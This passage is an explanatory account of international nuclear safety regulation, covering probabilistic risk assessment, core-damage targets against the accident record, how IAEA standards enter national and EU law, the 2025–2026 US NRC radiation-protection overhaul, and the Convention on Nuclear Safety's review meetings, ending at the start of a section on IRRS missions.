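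A safety case also has to change with the plant. In Finland, operators need a new assessment when they modify a plant and at each periodic review. STUK's *Deterministic safety analyses for a nuclear power plant* (2019) cites the IAEA requirement for safety assessment in its first paragraph.

Probabilistic assessment adds an estimate of how likely each accident is. The IAEA's *Development and Application of Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2024) distinguishes three levels. Level 1 estimates how often accidents would damage the reactor core, level 2 how often they would release radioactive material, and level 3 how often they would harm people or the environment. Most of the world's nuclear power plants have a level 1 assessment.

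This example of the calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that a plant loses its outside power once every 20 years, and that each of its two diesel generators fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. Suppose also that engineers restore power in time in nine cases out of ten. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is then 0.05 × 0.0001 × 0.1 per year, or once in 2 million years. An assessment adds up the frequencies of many such sequences.

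If a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel or a flood, disables both generators 1 time in 1,000, the frequency rises about elevenfold, to roughly one in 180,000 years. Most of the calculated safety came from assuming that the generators fail independently. Engineers have good records of how often individual pumps and generators fail, but far fewer records of how often they fail together.

These assessments are probably most useful for finding weak points. If one valve accounts for a third of the calculated risk, replacing it is a good idea even if the total is off by a factor of ten. The IAEA guide recommends using the results this way, alongside deterministic analysis, and updating the model throughout the plant's life. STUK's report to the Convention on Nuclear Safety describes Finnish operators doing so.

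### How often should a reactor core melt?

The usual reference values for core damage are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for existing plants and 1 in 100,000 for new ones. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. Proske traces the figure of 1 in 10,000 to a US regulatory document from 1982, and an international advisory group to the IAEA published similar values in 1988. The reference values are advisory, although some states have turned such values into strict limits.

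The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, we would expect one core damage accident worldwide about every 23 years (440 ÷ 10,000 = 0.044 a year). At 1 in 100,000, we would expect one about every 230 years.

For comparison, power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi have melted large parts of five cores, three of them at Fukushima. A broader count could add the smaller melts at Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, for a total of eight.

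| Basis | Rate per reactor-year | Interval with 440 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Target for new plants | 1 in 100,000 | 230 years |
| Target for existing plants | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years |
| Three major accidents | 1 in 6,700 | 15 years |
| Five melted cores | 1 in 4,000 | 9 years |
| Eight cores, including smaller melts | 1 in 2,500 | 6 years |

However the accidents are counted, the record is worse than the target for existing plants, but not by enough to prove that reactors as a group have missed it. If every reactor had exactly met the target, we would expect two accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more would still be about one in three. The chance of five or more melted cores would be about 5 percent, but that figure assumes that the cores failed independently, and the three at Fukushima did not.

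The record also mixes old plants with improved ones. Two of the three major accidents happened in the first 4,000 or so reactor-years, and only one in the 16,000 since. That looks like a large improvement, though a smaller one if one counts damaged cores, because three of the five were in the later period.

Operating experience is of almost no help in showing that new plants meet their safety target. Showing with 95 percent confidence that their rate of core damage is below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would take about 300,000 reactor-years without a single case, or nearly 700 years with 440 reactors. A claim that a new design meets its target therefore depends on calculation. Japanese operators, for example, now calculate rates between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 for their plants. These figures may be right, but nobody can check them against accident statistics.

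They also cover only what the analysts included. The IAEA guide warns that leaving out external hazards or shutdown periods can bias the conclusions, and before 2011 the risk assessment for Fukushima Daiichi did not cover tsunamis. Even a complete assessment under the guide excludes sabotage and other malicious acts, so it would give little idea of the danger to a plant in a war zone, such as Zaporizhzhia.

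A core damage rate also does not measure harm. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one melted core, although the first exposed people at the site boundary to about the annual public dose limit and the second contaminated large parts of Europe. Much of the difference came from level 4 of defence in depth, because Three Mile Island had a strong containment building that Chernobyl lacked.

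## How voluntary standards become binding law

Countries decide whether to apply the IAEA's standards, except in the IAEA's own operations and those it assists. Outside those exceptions, an operator that ignores a requirement in the standards breaks the law only if a statute, regulation or licence has made that requirement compulsory.

The agency's own operations are small. Its laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco use radiation, and an independent regulator on its staff oversees how they apply the standards. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reports that outside experts have reviewed this arrangement, using a procedure designed for national regulators.

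### Assistance agreements

Under Article XI of the Statute, the Board must consider whether a project's proposed health and safety standards are adequate before it approves the project. The state then accepts the standards for that project by signing an agreement with the agency, as an article in the IAEA Bulletin explains.

Jamaica's only reactor, a small research reactor at the University of the West Indies in Kingston, originally ran on highly enriched uranium. In 2013 Jamaica, the United States and the agency signed an agreement to supply low-enriched fuel instead. Agreements of this type typically require the state to send the agency a safety analysis before the fuel arrives and to wait for the agency's consent before operations start, so the agency's role at the Kingston reactor is close to that of a licensing authority.

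The obligation covers only what the agency assists. If the agency gives a hospital a radiotherapy machine, the standards apply to that machine but not to one the hospital bought itself. Only a few power plants ever came under such agreements, including Laguna Verde in Mexico and Krško in what was then Yugoslavia.

The indirect effect is probably larger. A country with even one machine needs a law on radiation, someone to inspect the machine and a record of where its source is. In the mid-1990s the agency realised that many of the states it was helping lacked these things, and it started a programme to build them in more than fifty countries. Once a country has a radiation regulator, the regulator's rules usually cover every hospital.

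### National law

If the standards apply to a reactor, they usually do so through national law. A government can copy the IAEA's text into its regulations, refer to it there, or write its own rules and compare them with the IAEA's.

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates passed a nuclear law that created a regulator, the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation, with the power to issue binding regulations. The authority based these mostly on the IAEA's requirements. It also hired experienced foreigners, including its first director general, William Travers, who had held the top staff post at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In December 2010 the operator submitted an application of about 9,000 pages to build the first two reactors at Barakah, and it received the licence in July 2012.

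Copying gave the country a full set of rules within a few years, but copied rules do not update automatically when the originals change. The authority had issued its design regulation before the Fukushima accident, so it had to ask the operator for a separate assessment of what the accident meant for Barakah.

Referring to the IAEA's text avoids this problem. Canada's transport regulations cite the agency's regulations "as amended from time to time", so a new edition takes effect without a new Canadian regulation. This lets IAEA committees in Vienna make part of Canada's law, which may be why governments seem more willing to adopt the agency's text this way for transport packages than for reactors.

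British law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and each nuclear site licence carries 36 standard conditions, most of them general. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge an operator's safety case against a set of Safety Assessment Principles. ONR benchmarked these principles against the IAEA standards, according to its *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*. An IAEA requirement therefore reaches a British operator mainly through an inspector's judgement, and the operator can argue that another method is as safe.

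European regulators have also put pressure on each other. In 1999 several of them founded the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), and in 2006 it published reference levels, which are specific requirements for existing reactors that draw heavily on the IAEA standards. There are now more than 300. Each regulator promised to write them into its national rules. The regulators then graded their own rules against each level and had colleagues from other countries check the grades. The promise had no legal force, but a regulator with many gaps had to explain them to its peers. Belgium turned the levels into law with a royal decree in November 2011.

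The wording can become stricter as a voluntary standard becomes binding law. The IAEA's requirements for operating plants call for regular safety reviews, typically at least once every ten years, but also allow alternative arrangements. WENRA's reference levels drop the "typically" and require a review at least every ten years, as EU law has done since 2014.

The United States is the main user of the alternative. Instead of a ten-year review, it relies on continuous inspection and on a separate assessment when an operator wants to run a plant beyond its original 40-year licence. American regulators never needed the IAEA's text as a starting point, because they issued general design criteria for power plants in 1971, seven years before the agency published its first design code. American rules probably influenced the early IAEA texts more than the reverse. The NRC follows and takes part in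 the agency's work, but writes its own regulations under its own statute.

### European Union directives

EU states have less freedom because nuclear directives bind them to specific results. Each state chooses the laws that will achieve those results, but the European Commission can take it to court if it fails to achieve them. The directives rest on the 1957 treaty that founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which is legally separate from the EU but shares its members and institutions.

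That treaty called for basic standards to protect workers and the public from radiation, and Euratom issued the first in 1959. The current directive on basic safety standards dates from December 2013. Its drafters worked alongside those of the IAEA's 2014 basic safety standards, which the European Commission co-sponsored, so the two texts have much in common. The directive is slightly stricter on workers because it limits their dose to 20 millisieverts in any single year, whereas the IAEA's limit of 20 is an average over five years. Under the directive, a national authority may allow up to 50 in a single year in special circumstances, if the five-year average stays at or below 20.

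Binding rules on reactor safety took much longer. The treaty did not mention reactor safety, and when the Commission proposed rules in 2003, several governments with nuclear plants or strong regulators blocked them. The directive that states accepted in June 2009 mainly requires each state to have a legal framework for nuclear safety and a regulator separate from bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. It also adopts the IAEA principle that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety. The directive added little to what these governments had already accepted in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, except that they could now be taken to court for failing to comply.

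After Fukushima, the states amended the directive in July 2014 to include a safety objective for the plants themselves. Operators must prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid early releases that leave no time for emergency measures outside the plant and large releases that would require protective measures without limits in area or time. Defence in depth and the ten-year review became legal duties. States must also take part in joint reviews of a chosen technical topic at least every six years.

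The objective applies in full only to plants that received their first construction licence after 14 August 2014. For older plants, nearly all of those in Europe, it is a reference for timely "reasonably practicable" improvements. The directive does not define that phrase or set a maximum frequency for core damage, so two regulators could still reach different conclusions about the same old reactor. The dose limits in the 2013 directive leave much less room for disagreement.

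### Transport

The rules for moving radioactive material are nearly uniform worldwide, and most are binding. In 1959 the UN Economic and Social Council wanted the IAEA to write the recommendations for radioactive cargo, because a UN committee was already preparing rules for explosives, acids and other dangerous goods. The agency published its first transport regulations in 1961, and the current ones are numbered SSR-6.

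The text becomes law in stages. The UN committee takes the IAEA's requirements into its Model Regulations, which cover nine classes of dangerous goods, with radioactive material as class 7. The Model Regulations do not bind anyone either, but the bodies responsible for each kind of transport copy them into codes that do:

| Transport | Code | What makes it binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sea | International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code | The Safety of Life at Sea convention, since 2004 |
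| Air | Technical Instructions of the International Civil Aviation Organization | Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention |
| Road, mainly in Europe | ADR | A 1957 agreement between states, which an EU directive extends to domestic journeys |

The codes change every two years. The agency published an edition of SSR-6 in 2018, and the UN committee adopted the new edition's changes that December. They took effect in the road and air codes in January 2021 and became compulsory at sea in June 2022. On the same cycle, the changes in the December 2025 edition will probably enter the codes in 2029.

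The strongest reason this worked for packages and not for reactors is that packages routinely cross borders. A reactor licence is valid only in the country that issued it. Under SSR-6, however, the country where a design originates can approve certain packages for highly radioactive material, and no other country on the route needs to approve the design again. (Packages for fissile material, which could start a chain reaction, still need approval from each country.) States accept the original approval because they know which tests the package has passed.

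It also helped that shipping and aviation already had binding treaties, which governments needed for petrol and explosives anyway, so nobody had to negotiate a new convention for radioactive cargo. Complying with strict new rules also cost less for transport than for reactors. A reactor rule might force a government to close plants that supply a large share of its electricity, whereas a transport rule means buying better packages, usually after a transition period.

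The rules are still not perfectly uniform. The United States has its own package regulations for domestic shipments, and the NRC takes years to bring them into line with the IAEA's. It adopted the 1996 edition in 2004 and the 2009 edition in 2015. Common rules also don't oblige anyone to accept the cargo. Some ports and shipping lines refuse radioactive material even when the package meets every requirement, which can delay medical supplies.

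### How far the United States is diverging

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The order blames the NRC for slow and costly licensing and says its radiation models "lack sound scientific basis". It requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, by 23 November 2026.

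The order instructed the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose carries some risk, and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Both ideas are also central to the IAEA standards. The order told the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

The NRC kept the model in its proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, calling it "the most appropriate model upon which to base a radiation protection framework", as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. The commission found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for regulatory use. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, report that it also rejected a threshold below which radiation would count as safe. They think keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court,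 because the NRC reached the same conclusion in a review that ended in 2021 and little new evidence has appeared since.

The NRC would, however, drop ALARA, which it argues is too subjective and leads to excessive caution at very low doses. It would instead use a "graded approach" that requires more precautions as doses rise. Employers would still have to train workers who expect to receive more than 1 millisievert a year and monitor those who may receive more than 5. But when doses are below the annual limit of 50, employers would no longer have a general duty to keep looking for reasonable ways to reduce them.

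They could use a cost-benefit test to show that further protection is not worthwhile. The proposal's example is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (a rem is 10 millisieverts). A shield that spared 20 workers half a millisievert each per year would avoid one person-rem a year, so it would be worth up to $5,200 a year. The ICRP estimates a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, so one person-rem corresponds to 0.0005 fatal cancers, and $5,200 per person-rem works out to about $10 million per fatal cancer avoided.

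This is close to what ALARA was supposed to mean, since the principle always took costs into account. The NRC says it wants to restore ALARA's original intent, and the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, complains that in practice people minimise doses regardless of cost. Kathryn Higley, president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gives an example in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. A worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could do more harm than the radiation. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, replies that the NRC should improve ALARA, because the principle already allows such trade-offs.

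The more serious problem is the limit itself. When the NRC last overhauled these rules, in 1991, it mostly followed the ICRP's advice from 1977, and it has never adopted the lower limit for workers that most other countries now use. The proposal would keep the annual limit and make it easier to exceed in a single year:

| Rules for workers, in millisieverts | Usual annual limit | Most in one year | Most over five years |
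|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA standards | 20, as an average | 50 | 100 |
| EU directive | 20 | 50, if authorised | 100 |
| US, current | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| US, proposed | 50 | 100 | 250 |

(The current US figures leave out planned special exposures, a rarely convenient procedure that already allows higher doses for particular tasks.)

American workers receive far less than the dose limit on average, and the NRC once used this as a reason not to lower it. But ALARA partly explains those low doses. Higley suggests that if ALARA goes, the United States may need to adopt the international limit. The industry expects doses to stay low anyway, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. That seems plausible for large, established plants, but less certain for new companies that haven't built a plant yet.

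The basic limit for the public would remain 1 millisievert a year, the same as the IAEA's, but operators could apply for higher limits case by case. They would also not have to analyse projected public doses below a quarter of the limit. A group of state attorneys general (2026) objected that the NRC was replacing an internationally recognised standard with a "nebulous" approach. The savings look modest, at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry in the NRC's draft analysis, although the NRC could not put a figure on every benefit.

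The NRC missed the deadline for this rule, which was still a proposal in early December. As of September, the NRC had scheduled the final version for 17 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The same schedule put the final versions of 14 other rules under the order after the deadline, including those on security, small reactors and the oversight of existing plants.

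Several other changes are complete. The first major reactor rule under the order, from October 2026, lets companies support a licence application with test data from military or Energy Department reactors. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A second October rule is meant to finish most contested licensing hearings in about a year, when they often used to take several (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule*, 2026). In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of reactor safety experts would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role*, 2026).

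None of these three changes lowers the safety requirements for a reactor, and faster licensing does not conflict with the IAEA standards. The order's effect on the regulator's independence is harder to reconcile with them. The order states that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power", and requires the agency to draft the new rules with the White House budget office and a government efficiency team. Congress split up the NRC's predecessor in 1974 largely because that agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A 2024 law had already directed the NRC not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily, and the order goes further in the same direction.

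The IAEA cannot object on legal grounds, because the United States never agreed to follow these standards at home. Foreign customers may have more influence. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* points out that an American reactor designed without ALARA could be hard to sell in countries that still require it. Every EU state requires it under the 2013 directive, so an American company that wants to build there would probably have to keep designing for the lower doses.

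## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its review meetings

The United States never agreed to apply the IAEA's safety standards at home, but in 1999 it ratified a treaty on the same subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The treaty took effect on 24 October 1996, and by April 2026 it had 98 contracting parties (97 states and Euratom). The parties promise to regulate their nuclear power plants properly and to report to each other every three years on how they do it.

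### What the treaty requires

Sixteen of the 35 articles in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) set out duties for the parties. The most important are:

| Article | What each party must do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Report before each review meeting on how it has carried out every obligation |
| 6 | Review existing plants, urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements, and plan to close plants it cannot upgrade |
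| 7 | Maintain a legal framework with safety rules, licences, inspections and enforcement |
| 8 | Give a regulator enough authority, staff and money, and separate its work from the promotion and use of nuclear energy |
| 9 | Ensure that prime responsibility for safety rests with the licence holder |
| 14 | Ensure that safety assessments take place before construction and throughout a plant's life |
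| 15 | Ensure that radiation doses stay below national limits and as low as reasonably achievable |
| 16 | Ensure that emergency plans exist and give neighbouring countries the information they need for their own |
| 17 | Assess sites, and consult neighbouring parties that a new plant could affect |
| 18 | Ensure that plants have several levels of protection (defence in depth) |

These duties are very general. Most articles require a party to take "the appropriate steps" towards some result and let it decide what is appropriate. The treaty sets no dose limit of its own and no maximum frequency for core damage, because the parties wanted to commit themselves to principles rather than detailed standards. Article 7, one of the more definite articles, requires each party to ban running a plant without a licence and to have the power to suspend or revoke licences.

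Article 6 leaves a government plenty of room to delay closing a plant. A party "shall" make all reasonably practicable safety improvements, but if those are not enough, the party only "should" carry out plans to close the plant as soon as practically possible. In choosing the date, it may consider its energy supply, the alternatives, and the social and economic impact. A government that depends on an old reactor for much of its electricity could therefore postpone closure for years without clearly breaking the treaty.

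Article 15 may cause the United States some trouble because it requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty that the NRC proposes to drop. The US government could reply that its graded approach achieves the same thing, and this might be enough because the treaty does not define "reasonably". Other parties can raise the issue at the next review meeting, in April 2029, but they cannot take it to a court.

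### Why it is called an incentive convention

The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". The treaty gives governments reasons to improve, such as advice from other regulators and the prospect of having to explain a weakness to them, but it has no inspectors or sanctions. Under Article 29, two parties that disagree about what an article means must consult each other at a meeting. The IAEA is only the secretariat, so it organises the meetings and passes on documents but does not judge whether parties comply. A party can leave with a year's notice.

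The drafters chose this design to attract as many countries as possible. US officials told the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit office, that the treaty's main purpose was to get developing countries and those with Soviet-designed reactors to commit to improvements (*Nuclear Safety*, 2010). A treaty with the power to close reactors would probably have deterred the governments whose reactors most worried other countries.

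### One review cycle, from 2024 to 2026

According to the NRC, each party must submit a national report in every review cycle, review the reports of others, answer questions, and take part in the meetings. The tenth cycle began on 5 September 2024 with an organisational meeting, at which the parties elected Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan as president and agreed to work in seven country groups. Each group included countries with large nuclear programmes, small ones and none. One group, which had a French chairman, included Canada, Ukraine, Ghana and Iceland.

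National reports were due on 1 September 2025. Each report is a self-assessment, as GAO pointed out when the treaty was new, so a country's own regulator and ministries largely decide what the reviewers learn. The other parties then had until 15 December to send written questions, and answers were due on 16 March 2026. Doing this seriously is a lot of work. According to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the French regulator's staff drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries. The regulator and the French operators also answered the over 240 questions that France received.

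The meeting ran from 13 to 24 April 2026 in Vienna, and the country groups took up most of the first week. France presented its report on Friday 17 April. A senior regulator described the country's rules and recent developments, and an executive from EDF, which runs the French plants, gave the operator's view. Other delegations asked about safety upgrades to old reactors, the reform of the French regulator, and staffing.

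After each discussion, the group wrote a report on the country and agreed on it by consensus. The report can include four kinds of finding. A "good practice" is something new that other countries could learn from, while an "area of good performance" is a significant achievement for the country concerned, even if others have already done it. A "challenge" is a difficult task or a weakness to correct, and a "suggestion" is an improvement that the group recommends. The group reviewing France found nine areas of good performance and one good practice, a plan for training enough nuclear workers. It also identified two issues for the regulator, which has to review several applications for new reactors at once and decide whether existing ones may run beyond 60 years.

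Together, the groups made 229 positive findings and 221 critical ones, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The positive findings included 22 good practices, five of them from Britain, which ONR (2026) presented as a success. These figures are hard to interpret because the groups applied different standards, despite new checklists meant to make them consistent. The critical findings may also be milder than the reviewers would have liked, because the country under review belongs to the group that has to reach consensus and can presumably resist a finding it dislikes.

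In the second week all the parties met to discuss problems that had come up in several groups, including an ageing workforce, extreme weather, unreliable supply chains and the use of AI in work related to nuclear safety. They also had to agree on a public summary report, again by consensus, and much of the bargaining over it concerned Ukraine. In 2023, forty states and Euratom had complained in a *Joint Statement*, published by the Canadian regulator (CNSC), that that year's summary did not accurately reflect discussions of the danger from Russia's invasion. The 2026 summary mentions that one party had lost control of a plant in an armed conflict, but that passage does not name Ukraine or Russia. The president put the parties' conflicting statements about the Zaporizhzhia plant in a separate report.

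### Who takes part

The table shows how participation has changed over the last three meetings. The 2017 figures come from Jammal's *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017), and the 2023 figures come from the Convention's *Summary Report* (2023). The pandemic prevented the 2020 meeting, so the parties combined two cycles in 2023, and the table shows the second of those cycles.

| | 2017 | 2023 | 2026 |
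|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 80 | 91 | 98 |
| Filed no report | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Filed late | 21 | 9 | 11 |
| Did not attend | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| Asked no written questions | 21 | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions to all parties | not given | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions left unanswered | not given | 72 | 79 |

The share of parties that filed no report rose from about 1 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2026. The treaty's growth explains some of this, since six of the 13 parties that filed nothing in 2026 were not among the 80 parties in 2017. The other seven were already parties, and all of them except Libya filed a report in 2017.

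This matters less for safety than it might seem, because none of the 13 has a nuclear power plant. Only China had operating plants among the eleven that filed late, and only Mexico did among the 33 that asked no questions. Countries without reactors, such as Mali, which filed no report, still have duties under the treaty, mainly to prepare for an accident in a neighbouring country. Bangladesh is more worrying, because it was building its first nuclear power plant and did not answer the written questions it received.

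Countries without reactors often lack the people to take part. In 2010, more than three-quarters of the parties that answered GAO's survey said they lacked the resources to send someone to every country group. The groups meet at the same time, so a delegation of two can follow only two of the seven. In 2017, delegates also cited competing demands on government money and some countries' lack of an independent regulator.

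Countries can also take part without contributing much. Jammal reports that some countries gave nearly the same presentation in 2017 as in 2014. Diplomats from the local embassy spoke for Mexico, Niger and Peru without enough technical support, which made the questioning less useful. A natural disaster had kept Peru's regulator at home. In 2023 the parties answered 99 percent of the written questions, but some answers had no technical substance.

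### How Switzerland tried to amend the treaty

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an addition to Article 18, which covers design. It would have required countries to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The controversial part was the requirement that "these objectives shall also be applied to existing plants" to find and make appropriate improvements.

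If the parties cannot agree on an amendment by consensus, two-thirds of those voting at a meeting can send it to a diplomatic conference, where it needs the support of two-thirds of all parties. It then takes effect once three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have. The treaty had 77 parties when the conference met, so Switzerland would have needed 52 votes and then 58 ratifications.

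The review meeting of spring 2014 agreed to send Switzerland's proposed amendment to a diplomatic conference. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna, prepared the conference and agreed that it should proceed by consensus, which gave every opponent a veto. The group concluded that the amendment would not win consensus, and Grossi proposed a declaration instead.

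The United States and Russia led the opposition to the amendment, according to diplomats quoted in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). One objection was that parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, and some might refuse. Another was the cost of refitting old plants. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* reported industry estimates that French operators were already spending about four times as much on refits as American ones. Some governments also thought it unclear what a duty to upgrade would mean technically. For example, old reactors have no core catcher like the one at Olkiluoto 3, and the amendment did not specify whether their owners would have to install a substitute.

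Russia's delegate gave a further reason in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (Berdennikov, 2015), welcoming the fact that the parties had not split. A split was a real danger, since an amendment would have left some countries under the old text and others under a stricter one. The argument also suited governments that did not want the stricter text.

In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, defended the decision not to force a vote. He expected support from countries without nuclear plants and from those, like France, whose laws already contained such requirements. But the United States, China and India could have declined to ratify the change, leaving their reactors exempt. Even if Switzerland had won the vote, the new rules might have applied mainly to countries that did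 not need them.

On 9 February 2015 the parties unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, whose text is in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). It contains three principles:

- Countries should design, site and build new plants to prevent accidents, to limit releases that cause long-term contamination, and to avoid early releases and very large ones.
- They should assess existing plants regularly against the same objective and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time.
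- National rules should take the relevant IAEA safety standards into account.

Wanner argued that the declaration is more specific than the amendment in places. He has a point, because the Swiss text did not mention early releases or regular assessments. But the declaration is not binding, and its principles are only meant to guide the parties "as appropriate". For existing plants, it also adds little to Article 6, which had required reasonably practicable improvements since 1996.

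The declaration's clearest effect is on the national reports, which now have to cover its three principles. Even this was contentious, and in 2017 the parties needed three extra sessions to agree on how far they should keep discussing the declaration. Most of those with nuclear programmes said they had no trouble with the principles, while a few reported technical difficulties in applying them to old plants. By 2023, every party with operating plants except one covered the principles in its report, and that one explained in its presentation how it met them.

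The declaration did not lead to stricter safety standards. The parties asked the IAEA to consider putting the declaration's technical content into the standards, and the Commission on Safety Standards replied that the relevant requirements already reflected it. In the EU, a very similar objective had been law since July 2014. The declaration could have made a practical difference mainly outside Europe, where its effect is difficult to separate from that of the upgrades many operators had already begun after Fukushima.

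### Which reactors count

The treaty covers land-based civil nuclear power plants, including on-site fuel and waste stores that directly serve them. It does not cover research reactors such as Jamaica's, naval reactors, or factories that enrich uranium or make fuel. A plant is no longer covered once its operator has permanently removed the fuel from the core and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a dismantling plan.

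This definition made sense in 1994, when nearly every civil power reactor was a large fixed plant, but it fits some newer designs badly. Russia has had a nuclear power plant on a barge in the Arctic since 2019, and it is not obviously land-based. Developers also want to build reactors that move from site to site, or that supply factories with heat rather than electricity, and these may not count as "power plants". If a reactor falls outside the definition, its government has no duty under this treaty to report on it or to consult neighbouring countries before choosing a site.

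France, Japan and Canada proposed in 2026 that the parties discuss which types of reactor should count. The meeting agreed that such a discussion was needed, but it went no further than asking its presidency to consider time for the subject at the next organisational meeting, so that the parties could take it up before April 2029. A shared interpretation would be much easier to reach than an amendment, which would have to pass all the hurdles that the Swiss proposal faced. (Even the existing wording needed attention. That same month, the IAEA proposed a correction to the French version of the definition, which did not match the other languages.)

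The treaty also covers only countries that have joined. By 2010, Iran was the only country with a nuclear power programme that had not. Russian officials told GAO that their further help with Iran's reactor at Bushehr might depend on Iran joining. The reactor began supplying electricity in 2011, and Iran was still not a party in April 2026.

The IAEA's *Joint Convention on the Safety of Spent Fuel Management* (1997), the sister treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste, opened for signature in September 1997 and took effect in 2001. It uses the same method of national reports and review meetings, so a country with nuclear power prepares two sets of reports for two groups of reviewers. The Joint Convention concerns more countries, because hospitals and industry produce radioactive waste even where there are no reactors. Its eighth review meeting took place in March 2025. Uzbekistan, which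 had no nuclear power plant, submitted its third report, according to Daryo's *Uzbekistan participates in IAEA plenary on spent fuel and radioactive waste management* (2025).

### Does peer pressure work?

The best evidence that the treaty strengthens safety comes from GAO's 2010 study. GAO surveyed 64 parties, and the 32 that responded operated 404 of the world's 437 reactors. Nearly all said the treaty had helped strengthen safety at home and worldwide. Three-quarters thought national reports had improved over the previous ten years. US regulators said that writing a report made people rethink routine procedures, because colleagues abroad would examine them.

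These are governments' opinions of their own treaty, so they probably overstate its benefits somewhat. The specific examples are more persuasive. Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO that the treaty had influenced their countries' decisions to make their regulators more independent and effective. Contacts at review meetings led Russia and Finland to develop a system for their plant operators to share information. After questions about its 2008 report, the United States agreed to discuss stricter radiation limits with its state governments and operators. It has still not lowered its annual limit for workers, which shows how little a government has to concede.

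Critics can point to Japan, which had been a party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start. An earlier summary report, apparently from 2008, noted "a high degree of compliance" among the parties. Japan's nuclear safety regulator was then part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Article 8 requires an effective separation between the two functions. Reviewers could read about this arrangement in Japan's reports and ask about it, but the government did not change it until after the Fukushima accident. If peer pressure could not get a rich country with a competent civil service to reorganise its regulator, it is unlikely to achieve much when the remedy costs billions.

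The treaty also has no performance indicators, so nobody can tell from the reports alone whether a country's plants are becoming safer. Half of the parties in GAO's survey said the lack of indicators made the treaty less useful. The industry already collects suitable figures, such as the number of unplanned automatic shutdowns, and the parties could add them to the reporting guidelines without amending the treaty. The difficulty is presumably that the figures would make it easy to rank countries.

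Secrecy is a harder problem because it also helps the reviews. Article 27 makes the debates confidential, and most parties told GAO that this was essential to frank discussion. But it means that voters and journalists rarely learn what a country's peers thought of its reactors, which weakens the reviews. According to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, since 2017 the IAEA has published every national report 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects, and no country objected after that year's meeting. Each government still decides whether to publish the questions and answers or the group's findings on its country, so the self-assessments are easier to find than the criticism of them.

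The examples suggest that peer pressure works best on governments that already want to improve and need arguments or advice. It has done little to close reactors. In 2010 Russia was still running 11 reactors of the Chernobyl type, and its regulators said that upgrades had made them safe enough. By contrast, the EU made membership conditional on closing the Soviet-designed reactors it considered unsafe, and Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia shut down all eight of theirs.

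## Review missions, industry inspections and incident reports

At the Convention's review meetings, governments judge each other mostly on documents. The IAEA also sends a review mission to observe practice on site when a country invites it. The companies that run reactors have a separate system of visits, whose results are confidential but can affect an operator's insurance premiums.

### An IRRS mission, step by step

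The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's regulator and the laws behind it, rather than its reactors. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), a government normally asks for a mission two or three years in advance. The agency can suggest one but cannot send a team uninvited. Japan, which hosted a mission in early 2026, made its formal request in the fiscal year that began in April 2023.

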